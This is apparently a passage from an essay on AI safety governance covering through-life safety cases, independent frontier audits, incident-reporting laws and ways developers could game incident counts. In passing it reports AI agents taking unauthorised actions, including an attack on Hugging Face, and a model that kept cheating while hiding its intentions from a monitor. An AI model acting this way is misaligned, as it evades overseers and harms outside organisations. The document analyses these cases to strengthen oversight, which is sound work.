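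Some researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, the same type of document the Nimrod had, which set out a structured argument that a system is safe and the evidence for it. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the idea in 1965, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to it in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. According to the paper, most AI safety cases are arguments that a finished model is safe to release because tests have found nothing wrong. Engineers in other industries start the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. The case that an aircraft is safe to fly rests on decisions made throughout its development as well as on its flight tests.

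The July incident supports them. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a safety case written for release would not have covered it. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms what its writers already believed. The Nimrod's safety case failed in this way, even though its industry had used the method for years. A through-life safety case therefore doesn't guarantee safety, but it gives type B and C measures a purpose, because each failed drill or unauthorised action is evidence against a particular claim in the safety case, and someone has to respond to it.

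### Audits

All of these measures depend on figures the developer collects about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information check these figures. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

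The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and consider risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Audit conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a developer can alter a model within days of an audit.

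Several of the contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems and would probably get more work if audits became common. This is a reason to examine details such as who pays the auditors, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. BP's internal audits found many of the problems at Texas City but had little effect, and companies that audit themselves have an obvious reason to be lenient.

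Outside investigators have so far had limited access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they concentrated on one week in July and did not examine how the company had handled the warnings. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what these would require, including the ability to run the models, interview staff and search the training data.

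In November OpenAI announced a pilot programme that gives four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material for security or commercial reasons. An auditor limited to what was agreed in advance may miss an event like the one in May, which happened in a training run that nobody thought dangerous.

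### What the law requires

Besides protecting some whistleblowers, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

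- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's files, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

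Most items on this list have the same defect as an injury rate. The theft of a dangerous model, for example, would not count until someone got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would count only if it qualified as deception, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. Developers that sign the voluntary code of practice, which sets out the details of this duty, agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the loss of model files, within five days, whether or not it injures anyone. This is closer to counting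 losses of containment, though it is less clear how far the duty extends to a research model that the developer never put on the market.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists investigations of such incidents as one possible source for the company's risk assessments. But none of these laws requires developers to report how many tasks their agents perform or how often their safeguards fail in drills, so regulators will receive reports of events without the totals needed to calculate a rate.

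Independent audits are mostly voluntary. California's Act requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it does not require an audit. Signatories to the EU's code agree to outside evaluation of their most capable models, with exceptions. Some members of the US Congress have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits, according to Reuters, but this was still a proposal in mid-November 2026.

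### Objections

Developers could manipulate these counts, most easily by widening what agents may do. If a company authorises its agents to use any computer they can reach, no action is unauthorised and the count falls to zero. It could also train its models until the monitor stops raising alerts. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating could keep cheating while hiding its intentions.

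Refineries can use similar tricks, such as underestimating a leak, and the remedies are similar too. A developer can publish the limits on its agents before the reporting period starts, and auditors can stage their own violations and sample the original records. The developer can also avoid training on the monitor's alerts or tying managers' bonuses to them. A company could still manipulate the count, but it would have to deceive an auditor rather than just choose a convenient definition.

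Companies may also suffer for reporting honestly. California's lawsuit relies partly on a number that OpenAI supplied, and a rival that never looked for violations would have no such number. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes an OpenAI spokesman complaining that the state was singling out one developer for a problem that every major AI company had found.

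But the lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of withholding details, and the company's silence about DSEwiki embarrassed it more than an early announcement probably would have. Compulsory reporting would remove some of the disadvantage, because every developer would have to publish. Another model comes from aviation, where NASA has run a confidential system for reporting safety problems since 1976. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation, but not after accidents or crimes. A similar arrangement could protect developers that report attempts their safeguards stopped, while leaving them open to lawsuits over break-ins at other organisations.

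The most important objection is that the next serious failure may look nothing like the last ones. OpenAI warned that "Future incidents may not resemble this one". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. Agents that leave thousands of excited messages on a shared board are fairly easy to catch afterwards, but more capable agents might leave nothing to count.

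Developers can solve part of the problem by measuring barriers instead of particular escape routes. Whichever route an agent takes, someone has to notice and stop it, and drills can test both. Cross cites a study by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8 per cent, with a plausible range of about 4 to 15 per cent. Testers can repeat this with each new model without waiting for an accident. The result applies only to similar conditions. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that its customers' models have. Here too, the results are less reliable if models can detect that they are being tested.

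Some catastrophic failures would not involve an unauthorised action by an agent. For example, a person may use an ordinary account to get a chatbot's help with a biological weapon, and the chatbot may never leave its normal scope. Developers need a separate measure for that danger, such as the share of disguised requests for weapons advice that their filters miss in tests. Fewer escaped agents would not show that the filters work, just as fewer leaks at one refinery unit would not show that the alarms work at another.
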